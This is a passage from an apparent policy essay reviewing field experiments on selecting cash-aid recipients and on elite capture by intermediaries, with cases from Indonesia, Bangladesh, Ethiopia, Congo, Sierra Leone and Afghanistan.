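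The estimate also leaves out theft, as the 2013 paper acknowledges, and results from Indonesia don't necessarily apply to other countries. Follett and Henderson cite studies that found elites influenced selection in China, Ethiopia, India, Malawi and Tanzania, and others that found little or no capture.

### When neighbours don't trust the process or don't know enough

Villagers in Indonesia were happier with community selection, but an experiment in Niger found something different. Each community there formed three committees, one of local leaders, one of women who weren't leaders and one of other non-leaders. According to Follett and Henderson, each committee ranked the households independently and the organisers averaged the three rankings, which would have made it hard for a leader acting alone to get a relative onto the list.

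In an experiment in Niger that Premand and Schnitzer published in 2021, people whose villages used a formula to select recipients were more likely to see the process as legitimate than people whose villages used committees. The formula was also more accurate at finding the poor, according to *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the experiment. Follett and Henderson report another of Premand and Schnitzer's findings, that villagers can be less satisfied when they believe others are manipulating the rankings for personal gain. Effective safeguards may therefore not be enough if villagers can't see that they work. A fund that wants community selection mainly for its legitimacy should ask people beforehand whether they would trust it.

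The case for local selection also depends on neighbours knowing about recent misfortunes that a formula would miss. *How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2025) tested this in Central Java, one of the provinces in the Indonesian experiments. Participants ranked other members of their community and decided who should get small cash payments. The researchers compared the rankings with several measures of welfare, some more sensitive to temporary shocks than others. They found little evidence that villagers' knowledge reflected temporary shocks better, and villagers mostly chose people who seemed less wealthy overall.

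This seems to conflict with the finding by Sumarto and colleagues that communities in the high-stakes trial and the national programme were more likely to choose households where someone had been ill. But both findings can be true, because neighbours may well know that a man has been in hospital without knowing how much his family has cut back on food. If so, a fund could ask villagers about events they can observe, such as illnesses, deaths and failed crops, and use the answers alongside a formula.

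Community rankings may still have an advantage over time. Follett and Henderson cite research in Burkina Faso where a formula was initially better than community rankings at identifying people with low consumption. After one year the community rankings were better, partly because communities gave weight to things that predicted future poverty. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a formula's accuracy falls by nine percentage points for each year its data are out of date. A fund that plans to update its list every five years should probably put more weight on local knowledge than one that can afford annual surveys.

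### Phone records instead of neighbours

Programs can use mobile phone data to select recipients without having a village head or an enumerator assess each household. A computer model uses survey data to estimate how phone use relates to consumption, then predicts the consumption of people who weren't surveyed. Aiken and colleagues compared this method with a formula and community meetings in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. They worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households and paid about $300 each to 22,000 households there.

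The researchers first surveyed the consumption of about 5,000 households. With the households' consent, phone companies turned their phone records into 1,578 statistics, such as how often people called, how they topped up their credit and which phone masts they used. The formula used 45 household characteristics. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood met to identify the poorest fifth of households, which would each receive about $9.

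The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21% of households. The formula correctly identified 52% of them, the phone data 32% and the community meetings 26%. A random draw would have found 21%, so the meetings did only slightly better than chance. The three methods ranked in the same order when the researchers looked for the poorest households within each neighbourhood, which was the task the meetings had been given.

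Public discussion may have been part of the problem. When surveyors asked people privately to rate eight households from their neighbourhood, the average ratings matched actual consumption about twice as well as the meetings' rankings did. Either some of what people knew did not come out in the meetings, or the rankings also reflected needs other than low consumption. The meetings tended to favour widows and widowers, as the Indonesian communities did. However, the private ratings did not affect who received money, and people might have been less frank if they had.

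The low accuracy in Bangladesh doesn't appear to be a fluke. Aiken and colleagues compared their results with programmes in several African countries, and both the formula and the meetings performed about as well as expected from that comparison. Poor people are also harder to identify in a small area where most families have similar living standards.

A fund has to weigh accuracy against the cost of selecting recipients. In Bangladesh, the formula cost $1.25 per household screened, while phone data cost almost nothing for each extra household. Community meetings cost more, at $2.33, although they had been much cheaper in Indonesia. The researchers combined cost and accuracy using the same assumption about the value of money as Alatas and colleagues. With a budget of about $5 million for 100,000 households, the formula achieved 58.5% of the gain from perfect selection, phone data 45.1% and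 the meetings 38.8%. Giving the money out at random would have achieved 32.6%.

In Togo the best method was instead to select recipients by phone data. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) had already tested this there, for a programme with enough money to pay 29% of the people who registered. Aiken and colleagues reran the comparison with a budget of about $5 million for 207,000 households, and phone data achieved 68.1% of the possible gain, compared with 65.7% for the formula. The formula was still more accurate, but the researchers estimated that it cost $4 per household, and the phone predictions were better than in Bangladesh. The Togo data didn't include community meetings.

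Whether surveys or phone data are the better way to select recipients depends largely on how much money is available per household screened. A $4 survey uses 40% of a budget of $10 per household, but less than 3% of a budget of $150. At that survey cost, Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data are the better choice below $15 per household in Bangladesh and below $51 in Togo. The village from the earlier examples, with $30,000 for 200 households, has $150 per household and is well above both thresholds. A global dividend that spread a small sum over many countries might fall below one or both.

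Selecting recipients by phone data bypasses the village head but creates other problems. About 4% of households in the Bangladesh survey had no phone, and the researchers assumed that they would be last in line for a payment. These households weren't poorer than the others, but households without phones could be poorer elsewhere. People might also change how they use their phones to qualify, and phone companies and regulators must agree to share the records.

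Residents of the Bangladeshi villages were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community selection fair than the phone-based selection. The comparison is weak because people chosen by the two methods received very different sums at different times, and the organisers had explained almost nothing about how the phone method worked. Still, a fund should expect people to object if nobody can tell them why they were left off the list.

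### Removing elite influence from a ranking

Another approach is to ask communities whom they would help, but remove the leaders' influence from the answers before using them. Follett and Henderson propose having a sample of villages rank their households. A statistical model then estimates how much weight the villagers gave to each observable characteristic, such as the type of roof, livestock or a widowed head of household. Officials can apply the resulting formula everywhere, including in villages that never held a ranking meeting. Unlike a proxy means test, the formula predicts how a household's neighbours would rank it.

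To deal with capture, the model includes one more characteristic, which is whether the household has a leader among its members or relatives. In simplified form:

score = (weights × household characteristics) + (w × elite connection)

Households with the lowest scores are the poorest and receive the money. If w is negative, a connection to the elite makes a household look poorer than it is. Once the model has estimated w, officials set it to zero and calculate each household's score from the other characteristics.

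Suppose that a good roof adds 2 points to a family's score, a motorbike adds 3, and a connection to the village head subtracts 1. Two families both have a good roof and a motorbike, but one is related to the head, so it scores 4 and the other scores 5. If families scoring below 4.5 are paid, only the head's relatives receive money. If the connection had no weight (w = 0), both families would score 5 and neither would be paid.

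Leaving the connection out of the model wouldn't solve the problem. If the head's relatives are more likely to have factory jobs and are also ranked as poorer than they are, the model could wrongly count factory work as a sign that villagers consider a household poor, and would then apply that error to every other village. Including the connection separates the two effects. Follett and Henderson found a small distortion of this kind in the weights on occupation when they left it out.

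They tested the method on data from the 2008–09 Indonesian pilot. Their estimate of w was −0.04, with a 95% range from −0.46 to 0.34, so there was little influence to remove. The corrected formula predicted community rankings about as well as the uncorrected one. Rankings from about 100 communities were enough for good predictions, so most villages could skip the long ranking meeting.

Because the Indonesian leaders showed little favouritism, the exercise couldn't test whether the method works where capture is severe. The method would also miss any influence on the ranking that the elite variable doesn't record, such as a head selling places on the list to strangers or rewarding unrelated people who voted for him. Officials would need an honest record of who is related to whom in the villages that do the ranking. The researchers in the Indonesian pilot asked several neighbours, whose combined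 answers are harder to falsify than the head's.

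## Experiments on intermediaries who control money or contacts

Researchers in three other countries have studied intermediaries who had more power over the people they served than the leaders in the Indonesian experiments did. In Ethiopia, village leaders controlled a cash budget and could keep part of it. In the Indian state of West Bengal, traders or political appointees chose which farmers could get subsidised loans and could keep dealing with those farmers afterwards. In Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, neighbourhood chiefs or state agents collected a property tax.

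### What Ethiopian leaders kept

Abay and colleagues tested whether leaders take more when they control more. They randomly assigned 180 villages to four versions of the small cash programme described in the first section. In 41 villages, the six leaders had 20,000 birr to distribute and had to follow five criteria, such as whether a household had trouble getting enough food. In 42 villages, leaders followed the same criteria but had only 10,000 birr. In 44 villages, they had 20,000 birr and wrote their own criteria. In the other 53, leaders followed the set criteria, but the 20,000 birr was imaginary.

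Before choosing any recipients, each leader separately proposed a share of the budget to keep for "administrative costs", from zero to 10% in steps of two points. The six then met and agreed on the figure that would apply.

| | Real 20,000 birr, set criteria | Real 10,000 birr, set criteria | Real 20,000 birr, own criteria | Imaginary 20,000 birr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share members proposed alone | 8.3% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
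| Average share groups kept | 9.6% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| Groups that kept the full 10% | 93% | 81% | 84% | 45% |
| Average amount kept | 1,922 birr | 843 birr | 1,800 birr | 1,298 birr |
| Estimated cost of visiting recipients | 134 birr | 151 birr | 159 birr | 195 birr |

With the larger real budget and set criteria, 38 of the 41 groups kept as much as they could. The researchers estimated what the work should have cost, excluding the leaders' time. A ten-minute phone call to every chosen household would have cost about 95 birr per village, and travelling to their homes instead about 162. Both phoning and visiting every household, with the journey back included, would have cost about 420 birr, less than a third of the 1,457 birr that the average group kept.

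Comparing the two budgets gives better evidence that leaders weren't keeping money to cover their costs. Leaders with 10,000 birr paid almost as many households as leaders with 20,000 birr, so they had about the same amount of work, but they kept less than half as much. If leaders had been recovering their expenses, the two groups would have kept similar amounts.

The leaders also kept a larger share of the larger budget, 9.6% compared with 8.4%, as the theory about larger sums predicts. That difference is only borderline statistically significant. The gap widens after subtracting the estimated cost of visits, which takes up a larger share of a small budget. The leaders then kept 9.0% of the larger budget and 7.2% of the smaller one, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

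Leaders were more generous with imaginary money than with real money. In the trial's registered plan, *Evaluating alternative targeting of social assistance in fragile settings*, Abay (2023) assumed that about half of the groups would take the maximum from an imaginary budget and that real money would raise that share by 23 percentage points. It rose by 41. If a fund asked leaders in advance how much they would need to keep, their answers would therefore probably be too low.

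### Why groups took more than their members proposed

In Ethiopia, groups of a village official, a religious leader and a teacher kept more than their members had proposed individually, whichever real budget they had. A fund that expects such people to restrain one another may therefore be mistaken.

To find out whose proposal mattered most, the researchers sorted the six proposals in each village from lowest to highest and estimated:

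share the group kept = a + θ1 × lowest proposal + θ2 × second-lowest + … + θ6 × highest proposal

If groups averaged their members' proposals, each proposal's weight (θ) would be one sixth. With real money, the highest proposal had a weight (θ6) of 1.09, so when it was one point higher, the group kept about one point more. The lowest proposal had almost no weight (0.07). With imaginary money, the highest proposal had no detectable effect.

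Suppose the members of a group propose 2%, 4%, 6%, 6%, 8% and 10%, which average 6%. The estimated equations predict that this group would keep about 9% of a real budget and about 7% of an imaginary one.

The individual weights are less reliable than this example makes them look. The proposals in a village tend to be similar, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. In the villages with the larger real budget and set criteria, no single proposal had a detectable effect, probably because almost every group there had reached the limit. A simpler measure still supports the same conclusion. With real money, the member who had asked for least ended up about five points further from the group's decision than the member with the fourth-lowest proposal, while the member who had asked for most ended up about two points closer.

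The researchers suggest that people find it easier to act selfishly when nobody outside the group can tell who wanted what. Another explanation is that the proposals had no consequences, so a leader could propose 4% to look generous, knowing that the meeting would settle the matter. The results with imaginary budgets give some support to this explanation. Neither the proposals nor the group's decision had consequences in that case, and the groups took only about half a point more than their members had proposed, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 points when the money was real. The trial can't separate the effect of deciding together from the effect of making a decision that has consequences, but the six-person committees did not protect the budget.

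### Whether keeping the money was capture

Whether the leaders captured this money depends on whether their separate fee already covered their work. The registered plan by Abay leaves this unclear because it describes the 10% allowance as "remuneration for their time". If the leaders understood it that way, keeping the money was closer to accepting a wage than to diverting aid. The trial shows that leaders will use nearly all of an allowance, but it doesn't show that leaders without one would steal.

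The 10% limit also makes it impossible to tell how much the groups would have taken without it. Of the groups with the larger budget, 93% took the full 10%, and some of them would presumably have taken 15% or 20% if they could. The limit may also hide part of the effect of budget size, because groups that wanted a larger share of the larger budget could not take it.

The allowance is a cost to the fund, whatever it is called. In the first case of the break-even table, raising the local route's administrative share from 3% to 12% reduces what the poor receive from $0.58 to $0.53 per dollar. That is still more than the $0.495 they receive by the direct route, so losing a tenth of the money wouldn't by itself rule out a village committee. In the second case, the local route was already slightly worse than the direct route, and the higher share widens the gap to about six cents.

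The sums in the trial were tiny, about $6 for each leader even with the larger budget. In the village with $30,000, a 10% allowance would give each of six leaders $500, as much as a poor household receives. Leaders might find it harder to justify keeping that much, or they might fight harder for it, and a fund can't learn which is more likely from an experiment with $360.

The leaders also didn't have to tell anyone in the village how much they had kept. Abay, Meles and Nigus (2025), in *Community Participation, Targeting Performance, and Administrative Capture in Community-Based Targeting*, describe a plan for a follow-up trial in 181 villages, with 20,000 birr again available in most of them. In 54 villages, the leaders must announce the total budget, the amount they are keeping, the proposed recipients and their reasons to at least two-thirds of the listed households. Residents then vote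 on the recipients, and their decision overrides the leaders'.

*Can Participatory Community-Based Targeting Improve Trust and Social Cohesion?* (Abay 2025), a second registration of the same experiment, specifies that the vote is anonymous. The vote concerns who receives money, not how much the leaders keep, so for administrative capture the trial mainly tests whether publicity is enough to embarrass the leaders. Many of them also took part in the earlier experiment and may remember that nothing happened to groups that kept the full 10%, which could make them harder to embarrass.

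### Favouritism and thin payments

Leaders can also divert money by paying their friends. *Targeting Social Assistance in Fragile Settings* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the same 180 villages. Before the leaders made any decisions, the researchers recorded whether each household belonged to the village leadership, had relatives in it, or was friends or family with one of the six leaders. They combined the answers into an index of how connected each household was to the leadership.

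With the larger budget and set criteria, a household one standard deviation above the average on this index was about 5 percentage points more likely to receive money. This advantage disappeared when the budget was smaller or imaginary. A lottery decided which villages got which budget, so the difference is unlikely to be because leaders' friends were poorer in some villages. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that favouritism grows with the money available, although it comes from a single trial with very small payments. Leaders with the smaller budget had to leave out more people, and they may have expected neighbours to complain first about any relatives on the list.

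Letting leaders write their own criteria did not make favouritism worse. Those who did so gave smaller amounts to connected households than leaders who followed the set criteria. They also left out only 7% of poor households, judged by 2019 consumption, compared with 20% for leaders with set criteria. By 2023 consumption the figures were 6% and 11%, a gap that could be due to chance. Leaders who wrote their own criteria often paid households because nobody in them was fit to work, a reason not on the official list. They were also more likely to include households close to recent fighting.

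Rules may still be useful. Abay and colleagues had no way to check whether leaders followed the set criteria, and they suggest that leaders can use unverifiable rules as an excuse. A leader who wants to pay his cousin can say that the cousin has trouble getting enough food. A fund that writes detailed criteria but never checks whether leaders follow them may give up flexibility for little protection.

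Leaders in all the villages spread the money widely. They could pay anywhere from one to all 20 of the households on their list. With the larger real budget and set criteria, they paid 80% of the households, although only about 30% were below the national poverty line. Halving the budget reduced the share of households paid to 72% and cut the average payment by 43%, from 1,163 birr to 666. The researchers had expected the number of recipients to fall about twice as much.

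The money went to the right people in the leaders' own judgement. In the villages with the larger budget and set criteria, 97% of the households they considered among the poorest received something, compared with 13% of those they considered among the richest. When households were ranked by their 2019 consumption instead, 82% of the poorest fifth and 78% of the richest fifth received money. The consumption survey was four years old and predated much of the country's recent conflict, which may explain part of the gap between the two measures.

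A programme can fail in its purpose without any theft if leaders spread the money too thinly. If leaders in the $30,000 village behaved like the Ethiopian ones, they would keep nearly a tenth and divide the rest among about 160 households. Each household would get about $170, whereas the full sum would give the 60 poorest $500 each. A fund that wants larger payments should set the number of recipients rather than leave it to local leaders, as the researchers in Indonesia did. It should also expect some resistance, because the Ethiopian leaders seem to have worried more about leaving out a needy family than about paying a comfortable one.

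### Traders and political appointees in West Bengal

In the Ethiopian trial, every birr the leaders kept came out of the money for recipients. Some intermediaries have interests closer to those of the people they choose. Maitra, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Targeting of Agricultural Credit Programs*, compared two kinds of agent who chose which smallholder farmers could get loans. In some places the agent was a private trader in farm goods, and in others it was someone appointed by the local government.

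Farmers in both schemes were equally likely to take up the loans and repay them, so a bank's own accounts would have shown no difference. Borrowing and farm output also rose by similar amounts. But only the farmers whom the traders had chosen earned significantly higher profits, because their costs per unit of output fell. For example, if two farmers each sell crops worth $500, and one spends $400 growing them while the other spends $340, the second makes a profit of $160 rather than $100, which is 60% more.

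Maitra and colleagues found some evidence that traders know which farmers are good at their work and picked better ones, but this explains little of the result. Among farmers of similar ability and with similar amounts of land, those in the traders' scheme still cut their costs more. In a 2021 version of the paper, the researchers also report that traders' closer connections to farmers could not account for the difference. However, traders had more contact with the farmers after choosing them.

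The researchers argue that traders gave those farmers business advice. A trader who buys and resells crops earns more when his suppliers do well, and he knows enough about the market to help them. A political appointee doesn't have the same knowledge or the same reason to help. The evidence for advice is indirect because it rests partly on a model of how traders earn their living, but the explanation fits the increase in contact.

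These results don't carry over easily to cash payments. A lender may discover that a loan went to the wrong borrower when it isn't repaid, but a grant has no repayment to reveal the mistake. A trader choosing who receives a dividend might also favour the farmers who supply him over a widow who grows nothing to sell, or press customers who owe him money to hand over their dividends. Still, the experiment shows that two intermediaries can look the same on paper while one does much more for recipients. A fund choosing between local people for a job should ask which of them would gain if the recipients prospered.

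### Chiefs as tax collectors in Kananga

Collecting tax, like paying out benefits, poses the problem of trusting a local person with public money. In 2018 the government of the province that includes Kananga ran a property tax campaign covering 356 neighbourhoods and about 45,000 properties. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2022), in *Local Elites as State Capacity*, randomly assigned each neighbourhood to have its tax collected by either state agents or city chiefs.

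The chiefs settle property disputes and organise residents' unpaid work on roads. They often hold office for life and receive no regular pay. In the campaign, described in an earlier version of the paper by Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2020), owners owed about $2 or $9 a year, depending on what their house was made of. Collectors went door to door to register properties and ask for payment, then returned to households that hadn't paid. Both kinds of collector earned a commission on the money they deposited in the government's account, so the size of the reward can't explain any difference between them.

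Where chiefs collected the tax, the share of owners who paid was 3.2 percentage points higher and revenue was 44% higher. A three-point increase could raise revenue that much only because few owners paid the tax, whoever collected it.

Chiefs were also about two percentage points more likely than state agents to take bribes. Their commission rewarded them for collecting tax but was too small to remove the temptation. Suppose a chief earns 50 cents for collecting a $2 tax. A property owner can offer him $1 not to collect it, and both come out ahead. But chiefs assessed properties more accurately than state agents did and were more likely to exempt elderly and disabled people, as the law requires. Residents' trust in the government did not fall.

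Balán and colleagues then asked why chiefs collected more than state agents. The chiefs' advantage appeared only after registration, when collectors could choose which households to revisit. During registration, every collector had to go to each house in order, so chiefs couldn't use their knowledge of the neighbourhood to decide where to go, and they collected no more than state agents did. Chiefs didn't visit more often than state agents, and they weren't better at persuading people.

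A third group of neighbourhoods tested this more directly. State agents there spent half a day with the local chief, who went through the property register line by line and told them which households were able and likely to pay. The agents then did the collecting themselves. The share of owners who paid was 2.2 percentage points higher than where state agents worked without advice, about two-thirds of the gain from using chiefs. The advice helped more when the chief had scored better on a short quiz about local households. The rest of the chiefs' advantage may come from knowledge that is hard to pass on in one meeting, such as which week a family will have cash.

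Villagers in Central Java seemed to lack that kind of knowledge when Trachtman and colleagues tested whether they could recognise temporary hardship. The two findings may differ because a chief who has spent years settling his neighbours' disputes knows more than an ordinary resident. He could also earn a commission by using what he knew.

All of the extra taxpayers came from houses in the lower, $2 category. Chiefs were less likely than state agents to revisit the better houses, but they don't appear to have protected well-off neighbours. Owners in the $9 category were equally likely to pay whoever collected, and the people who paid chiefs had about as much income and ready cash as those who paid state agents. The researchers calculate that the government would have to consider a dollar of bribes 15 times as important as a dollar of revenue before it should prefer state agents. That calculation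 covers a single campaign and doesn't count any power that chiefs might gain if they collected the tax for many years.

A fund could copy the third group by asking a chief what he knows and then sending the money without him. In Kananga the chiefs seem to have answered honestly, since they recommended the same kinds of household to state agents that they visited when they collected the tax themselves. But a chief has more reason to lie to a fund than to a tax office. Telling a tax collector that a neighbour can pay does the neighbour no favour, while a neighbour he describes to a fund as poor may receive $500 and owe him something in return. A fund would therefore need to compare the chief's answers with those of other residents.

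## Experiments on community-driven development

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly worked with existing intermediaries and varied their tasks. Community-driven development (CDD) is more ambitious. An elected village committee spends a grant with help from outside facilitators, and supporters expect it both to deliver useful projects and to leave the chief or headman with less power after the grant ends.

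An evaluation of community-driven development (CDD) has to check separately whether the village got its projects, whether leaders took more than their share, and whether anyone else gained power. A village can get a good school without any theft while the same few men still decide everything. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) puts the World Bank's spending on CDD at $85 billion over the approach's first two decades. Randomized trials in several countries now provide evidence on all three questions.

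### How a grant should weaken a chief

The grant gives villagers a reason to meet, and the programme's rules specify who must attend. Women and young men, who often face disapproval for speaking in front of their elders, get seats on the committee. They choose a project, keep accounts and question the people who handle the money. After a few years of practice, they should find it easier to do this without a facilitator present.

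Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, in *Reshaping Institutions*, turned this idea into a model with a prediction that researchers can test. In simplified form, a village builds something when:

benefit > (cost of materials − grant) + cost of organising

Suppose a concrete floor for drying grain is worth $500 to a village. The materials cost $400, and getting it built takes meetings, arguments and collections, which villagers count as another $200 in time and trouble. The village won't build the floor, because the total of $600 is more than the floor is worth. If a grant pays for $300 of the materials, the total falls to $300 and the village goes ahead.

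Suppose the grants have ended and the village wants a second floor. If experience with the committee has cut the cost of organising to $50, the total is $450 and the village can build without help, but it can't if organising still costs $200. While the grants last, new buildings could be due to the money or to better organisation. Afterwards, only better organisation can explain any difference, so researchers learn most by watching what villages do after the programme ends.

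Asking people what they think is less reliable than observing what they do, because villagers who have spent years with facilitators know they are supposed to say women make good leaders. The researchers in Sierra Leone and Congo therefore gave villages something new, such as money or a useful object, and recorded what happened to it.

### GoBifo in Sierra Leone

GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio) was a World Bank-funded government programme. It began in 2005, three years after the end of a civil war that some scholars blame partly on chiefs and officials who shut young men out of decisions. A lottery assigned 118 villages to the programme and another 118 to a comparison group. A typical village had about 50 households and received $4,667 over three and a half years, or roughly $100 per household.

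Each facilitator looked after six villages, lived in one of them and spent about a day a week in each. Facilitators helped villagers form a development committee, write a plan and open a bank account. One of the account's three signatories had to be a woman, and a village had to show that women and young people were taking part before it could receive its next instalment.

Grants made up 47% of the project's $1.9 million budget, and the rest went to facilitation, management and monitoring, so c in the break-even rule from the theory section would be 0.53. Even with no theft and 60% of the benefits going to poor households, the poor would receive $0.28 per dollar, compared with $0.495 from the formula and mobile payments in the first example. This comparison is rough, because a well can be worth more to a village than it costs. But spending this much on facilitation makes sense mainly if it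 has lasting effects.

The programme delivered its projects. About 8% of comparison villages had a working hut for a traditional midwife in 2009, and GoBifo raised the share by 17 percentage points. It raised the share with a working latrine by 21 points, from 46%. Villages in the programme also had about three small traders, compared with 2.4 in comparison villages, and their households owned more. However, these villages were half as likely to have asked another donor for money, so GoBifo's grants may have partly replaced other fundraising.

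Leakage seems to have been low. The researchers asked villagers about 273 payments in the programme's accounts, and villagers confirmed 86.5% of them. For the others, GoBifo produced vouchers signed by a field worker and either the chair or the finance officer of the village committee. Villagers disputed some of these payments because they had received building materials whose value they didn't know. But the signatures are weak evidence, because a chair and a field worker who had shared the money would also have signed.

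### What the villages did afterwards

The researchers tested whether power had shifted by setting up three situations in all 236 villages as the main phase of the programme ended.

In the first, each village received six vouchers for building materials, each worth about $17 if the village added $33 of its own. A village that used all six would have $300 of materials, which it could have resold at a profit, so using them was worthwhile if people could organise a collection. Among programme villages, 52% used at least one voucher, compared with 54% of comparison villages. Four years of practice with committees, plans and bank accounts had not made it easier to raise money.

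In the second activity, each village chose between a carton of batteries and bags of salt, both worth about $40. Enumerators stood outside the meeting and recorded who spoke. On average, about 25 women attended but only two spoke, and GoBifo had no detectable effect on this. In two villages, the chief decided in less than a minute without consulting anyone.

In the third, each village received a large plastic tarpaulin, which people in Sierra Leone use to dry grain or mend a leaking roof. Researchers came back unannounced five months later to see who had it. Nine in ten villages had used it, 86% of them for something public, such as drying rice or holding a ceremony. In fewer than 3% of villages, someone had patched his own roof with it. Villages with and without GoBifo used their tarpaulins in much the same way.

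Capture of the tarpaulin was rare when everyone had seen it arrive. The researchers suspect they would have found more capture if they had quietly handed it to the headman. Most villages also kept the tarpaulin at the chief's house, so he controlled it even when he didn't take it. It was also worth far less than the $30,000 in the village example, so there was less temptation to take it.

One reason for the lack of change is that chiefs and elders ran the new committees. About half of the comparison villages also had a committee, often because aid groups had set one up during the war. In both sets of villages, 52% of committee chairs were chiefs, other traditional officials or elders, and 88% were men. In GoBifo villages, 57% of treasurers were women, compared with 31% in the comparison villages, but holding the post did not lead women to speak more at later meetings.

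Casey and colleagues measured 334 outcomes, and some of them were bound to differ by chance. They therefore decided before analysing the data which outcomes would test which hypothesis, and they combined each group into an index:

score on one measure = (village's result − comparison average) / standard deviation among comparison villages

index = average of a village's scores

GoBifo improved infrastructure and economic activity by 0.298 standard deviations. If these measures follow a bell curve, that would move a typical village from the middle of the comparison group to about the 62nd percentile. The effect on institutions, which included trust, participation and the role of chiefs, was 0.028 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

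To show why this discipline matters, the researchers wrote two false accounts using their own data. One used the finding that people in GoBifo villages were 11 percentage points less likely to say that everyone had an equal say over the tarpaulin, along with a few similar results, to argue that the programme had damaged village institutions. The other used the finding that villagers were 6 points more likely to say that a chief had not had the most influence over it, and argued that the programme had improved them. A fund that evaluated its own village committees could easily publish a favourable account like the second, so it should say in advance which results would count as failure.

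### A $1,000 test in eastern Congo

The Tuungane programme was much larger. From 2007, two aid organisations, the International Rescue Committee and CARE, worked in 1,250 war-affected villages with about 1.78 million people. Public lotteries decided which communities took part. Villagers elected committees, received training in leadership and "good governance", and chose and carried out projects.

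*Social and economic impacts of Tuungane* (Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt, 2014) confirmed that the programme completed many projects, that these matched what people wanted, and that people were satisfied with them. To see whether the programme had changed how villages handled public money, the researchers then ran a separate scheme that gave $1,000 to villages inside and outside Tuungane and let each village manage the money as it liked. The published version, *Exporting democratic practices* (Humphreys, Sánchez de la Sierra and Van der Windt, 2019), reports 457 villages in this part of the study.

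This grant is a better guide to an AI fund than a tarpaulin, because it was cash, it was larger, and no rules forced villagers to share the decision. The study examined how each village chose who would manage the money, whether those people kept accounts, how much of the money could be traced, who benefited, and how far chiefs dominated.

Tuungane had made little difference. Close to half of the committees that managed the $1,000 were elected, but villages that had never been in the programme held elections just as often. Tuungane villages put slightly more women on these committees. There was weak evidence that people trusted each other more, little evidence that they were better off, and scattered evidence of harm.

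The researchers also tested the rule that half of the committee members must be women. They dropped it in a random subset of Tuungane communities, and women still made up about 30% of members there. Committees that followed the rule chose different projects, but the differences did not match what women in the villages said they wanted. Villagers' views on the role of women did not change.

Humphreys and colleagues suggest several reasons why the programme had so little effect. The sums per person were small. The programme relied on showing people another way of doing things and didn't change who owned the land or who depended on whom. And many villages already did well on the researchers' measures of governance, so a programme to make leaders more accountable may have had little to improve. This last explanation also fits what happened with the tarpaulins in Sierra Leone.

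A fund can't tell from any of these explanations what would happen with more money. GoBifo's grants were about $16 per person over three and a half years, while the $30,000 in the village example is $30 per person, paid all at once.

### Votes and mandates in Afghanistan and Indonesia

A fund might achieve more by changing how a village makes one particular decision than by trying to change the village as a whole. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov tested this in Afghanistan, where the National Solidarity Programme gave grants to villages that elected a council by secret ballot. They studied 500 villages, a random half of which joined the programme.

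The 250 programme villages were also randomly assigned to choose their projects either by secret-ballot referendum or at a consultation meeting, which was closer to local custom. *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (2017) reports that the preferences of village elites influenced the projects chosen at meetings but not those chosen by referendum. Referendums therefore reduced elite capture of the choice of project, and villagers were also more satisfied after them.

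A later study by the same researchers examined how villages distributed food aid. Aid was better targeted in villages where an elected council was clearly in charge of it than in villages without a council. But where nobody had specified whether the council or the customary leaders were in charge, having a council led to more embezzlement and less inclusive decisions. With two sets of leaders and no clear division of work, each may have expected a share, and villagers couldn't easily tell whom to blame. A fund that sets up a new committee alongside a chief could therefore increase theft unless it announces which of them is responsible for the money.

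Benjamin Olken compared two ways of choosing projects in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages held a direct vote, and others used the usual meetings of representatives. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports that the vote made people much happier with the result and more willing to contribute to it. The vote had much less effect on the projects themselves, although there was some evidence that it led to projects proposed by women being placed in poorer parts of the village.

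The difference between the two countries may be that Indonesian leaders had less influence to lose, which would fit the low levels of favouritism that Alatas and colleagues found in experiments there. Olken's results are another reason not to judge capture by satisfaction, since holding a vote could make villagers happier without moving much money towards the poor.

### Whether the programmes needed more time

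Critics of these trials, including the sociologist Michael Woolcock, have argued that institutions change slowly and not always steadily. A chief's family may have ruled for generations, so four years could be too short to see any effect. This objection was reasonable because most trials had measured results during the programme or soon afterwards. Katherine Casey's 2018 review of the trials found that CDD delivered infrastructure well but had little discernible effect on institutions.

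Casey and colleagues tested the objection by returning to all 236 Sierra Leonean villages in 2016, eleven years after GoBifo began. The programme had continued in a lighter form, giving 60 of the original 118 villages another $1,300 each and keeping its staff on the government payroll. It cost about $5 million over the whole period. The table shows the difference between programme and comparison villages in each year.

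| Difference between GoBifo and comparison villages | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and economic activity (index) | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Working public facilities, out of 12 types | 1.0 more | 1.0 more |
| Share of villages with a development committee | 40 points higher | 17 points higher |
| All institutional measures (index) | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Role of chiefs and elected government (index) | 0.056 | −0.050 |

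The physical results lasted well. Programme villages had 3.5 of the 12 types of facility in working order and comparison villages 2.5, almost the same as seven years earlier. By contrast, nearly half of the wells that a European donor built in Kenya in the 1980s stopped working within a decade. Economic growth had allowed comparison villages to catch up only partly in trade.

The committees lasted less well, as many villages had set one up to receive GoBifo's money and let it lapse when the money stopped. The last row of the table matters most for entrenchment. Neither of its figures is distinguishable from zero, so even after eleven years researchers had detected no change in how chiefs and elected government shared authority.

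The overall effect on institutions in 2016 was positive and unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. At 0.066 standard deviations, it would move a typical village from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Some of the effect came from measures that are weak evidence of a change in power. The largest gains in collective action were in whether a village had a committee or a communal farm, both of which GoBifo had helped to create or pay for. Villagers' trust increased mainly towards aid organisations and people from outside the village.

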